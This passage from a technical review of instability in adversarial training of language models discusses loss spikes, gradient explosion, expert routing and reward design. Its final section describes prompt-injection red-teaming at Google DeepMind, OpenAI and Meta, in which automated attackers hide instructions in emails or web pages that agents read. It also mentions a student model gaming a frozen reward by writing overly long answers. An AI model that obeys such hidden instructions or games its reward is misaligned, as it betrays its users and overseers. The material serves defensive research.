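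Three remedies prevented these late failures and kept the rounding errors small. One is z-loss, which the PaLM team introduced to penalise large output logits. Another subtracts the average output vector after every update, and the third uses a simpler optimiser for the output layer. Other spikes were faster and temporary, and skipping the data that triggered them only postponed them. Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to provoke these failures, and they caution that the results may not fully apply to spikes in larger models.

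Adversarial fine-tuning runs of a few hundred steps are too short to reveal delayed failures. If a longer min-max run failed late, researchers might blame the adversary when the cause was a rounding problem. Repeating the run with a 32-bit output layer would help distinguish the two causes.

### Gradients that multiply from layer to layer

Ren and colleagues studied ordinary training runs that ended in gradient explosions. All four models they trained with AdamW failed: the 5-million-parameter model after about 30,000 steps, the 40-million one after 50,000, the 1-billion one after 2,000, and a 3-billion mixture-of-experts model after 3,000.

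Before the explosions, the weight matrices had begun to act mainly along one direction. Ren and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with four singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 4. If training concentrates the same sum of squares in one direction, the stable rank falls to 1 and the largest singular value doubles, so the matrix can stretch a signal twice as much.

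The stretching in neighbouring layers compounds if their main directions line up. Let M be the least that any layer can stretch a signal, and a the alignment between neighbouring layers, from 0 to 1. Over L layers, the total stretch is at least (aM)^L/a. With 24 layers, as in the smallest model, (aM)^L is about 80 when aM = 1.2 and about 17,000 when aM = 1.5. Gradients pass back through the same layers and can grow the same way.

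Every 100 steps, their optimiser, MSign, makes all of a matrix's non-zero singular values equal while keeping the matrix's overall size. With MSign, all four models trained stably, and training slowed by at most 6.7%. In tests on the two smallest models, applying MSign only to the attention layers prevented failure, but applying it only to the other main layers did not. Ren and colleagues regard their mechanism as sufficient to cause failures but do not claim that it causes all of them.

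Ren and colleagues' settings for their 1-billion-parameter model may also have been fragile. K2-Horizon's 0.9-billion-parameter model, which used a 20% lower learning rate and batches about 127 times as large, trained for 600,000 steps with only three rollbacks. A min-max experiment that reuses fragile settings could fail for the same reason as an ordinary run.

### Routing in mixtures of experts

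*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability in training mixture-of-experts models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Rolling training back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Loss spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse.

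The developers found two remedies. They limited some of the values inside the experts to between −10 and 10. They also chose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters and used the current parameters for the rest of the computation. The second remedy added about 20% to training time while active, so they switched it on only after a spike and off again later. They say they don't fully understand why either remedy works.

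A lag between two players is a main cause of cycling in min-max games. Using older parameters deliberately introduced a lag here, but it helped, presumably because the router and the experts had been reinforcing each other's changes instead of opposing them.

### Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward

Reinforcement learning can fail even when no adversary changes the reward. For example, with a frozen discriminator, GAD's student learned to earn a high reward by writing very long answers.

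A fixed reward can also make a model's behaviour fragile. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that a tiny change in the reward can completely change the best policy when several answers are almost equally good. If two answers earn 1.00 and 0.99, the best policy always gives the first, but raising the second reward by 0.02 makes it always give the second. A bonus for varied answers removes this jump. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the same change would lower the first answer's share only from about 52% to 48%. This result concerns ideal policies, not training runs that diverge. However, a co-trained discriminator changes the reward constantly, so the bonus probably matters more in adversarial training.

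Reinforcement learning can also collapse after a single disturbance. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while three algorithms learned to control a simulated running animal. PPO, which is also common in language model training, collapsed and did not recover. The other two, SAC and TD3, remained stable. The experiment did not involve a language model, so it shows only that PPO can be fragile without an adversary.

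Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of instability. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported that GRPO could cause irreversible collapse in very large models. GRPO scales each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it. In one 30-billion-parameter model, the router changed about 10% of the experts it chose for the same answer after each update, which made these ratios erratic. The team's alternative, GSPO, uses one average ratio for the whole answer. If each token's log-ratio had an independent error of 0.1, the average over 1,000 tokens would have an error of about 0.003.

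### When a second network is not an adversary

FlowRL is a useful comparison because it trains a second network alongside the language model, but the two work towards the same goal. It was designed to preserve varied answers by making each answer's probability depend on its reward, instead of always favouring the best one. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r, both networks minimise

(log Z(x) + log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − βr)²

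Here π is the model, π_ref is its starting version, and β is a constant. Z(x) is the number that makes the target probabilities sum to one, and the second network learns to estimate it.

This network starts from random weights, so its early estimates are poor. Suppose the expression in brackets should be 0.5 for a bad answer and −0.5 for a good one, so that training makes the bad answer less likely and the good one more likely. If the estimate of log Z is 5 too high, the values become 5.5 and 4.5, and training makes both answers less likely.

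In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) blame this network for FlowRL's instability. The size of FlowRL's gradient exceeded one million on 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO's never passed about 6. Replacing the network's estimates with random numbers did not reduce average accuracy on a set of maths tests, which was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original. However, FlowRL's gradient figures came from its developers' public training logs, so other settings may have differed from those in Liu and colleagues' own runs.

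GFlowRL removes the second network. It estimates log Z from the group of answers the model has already written for each prompt, much as GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Accuracy rose to 40.9%. GFlowRL also trained stably in three settings where FlowRL diverged. In one, a model learned to write attacks on other models. The other two used mixtures of experts with 30 and 235 billion parameters.

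GFlowRL made other changes, including clipping extreme errors, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause. Removing the clipping lowered accuracy to 37.0% and made the average gradient about six times as large, though still below 1. The second network therefore seems the more likely cause of the explosions. But the clipping test used a 7-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues report no such test on the mixtures of experts. The largest GFlowRL run also lasted only 30 steps. GRPO completed 100 steps on the same model without diverging, so reinforcement learning does not always fail on mixtures of experts.

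FlowRL's failure suggests that some of the instability in adversarial training could come from adding an untrained network, whether or not that network is trained against the model. The discriminator warm-ups in GAD and VARL reduce this risk.

### Rounds of attack and retraining at large developers

The adversarial training that large developers have described publicly mostly alternates between finding attacks and retraining the model. Much of it concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that repeatedly revise the hidden text based on Gemini's responses. Google DeepMind then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore such instructions and carry out the user's request, and attacked it again. The new version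 was harder to attack but still vulnerable.

OpenAI described a similar loop in December 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker, which could test an attack in a simulator, see how the agent responded, and revise the attack. When this attacker found a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trained an updated agent against them and released it. OpenAI didn't make clear whether it also kept training the attacker while it retrained the agent.

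In a 2023 project called MART, Meta researchers alternated between training an attacking model and training its target. In each round, the attacker learned to write better prompts for the current target, and the target then learned to answer them safely. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 85%. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame train attackers and defenders together, but both are research projects and don't describe how a company trains its released models.

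DeepSeek-V4, a released model, comes closer to simultaneous training. One network writes answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. Its developers describe the resulting scores as highly robust. But the judge earns no reward for defeating the writer, so this is not a min-max game.

Training in rounds prevents cycling within a run because the attacks stay fixed while the model trains, so the model minimises an average loss over a fixed set of examples. Ordinary loss spikes can still occur, but developers can handle them with the usual remedies.

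Training can still cycle from one round to the next, as Balcan and colleagues proved for a linear classifier. Keeping old attacks in the training data should reduce this risk, much as RARO's replay buffer did, but developers also have to guard against over-refusal.

Rounds also leave the released model exposed until the next update. Attackers can keep adapting to the unchanged model, and an attack the developer's search missed will keep working until someone finds it and retrains the model. Shorter rounds reduce this delay but leave less time to test each version.

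None of these developers gives training instability as its reason for working in rounds. OpenAI emphasises finding and fixing attacks before outsiders can use them. Rounds also suit how companies release models, since each round produces a fixed version that they can test first. Their use of rounds is therefore not evidence that they tried simultaneous training and found it unstable.
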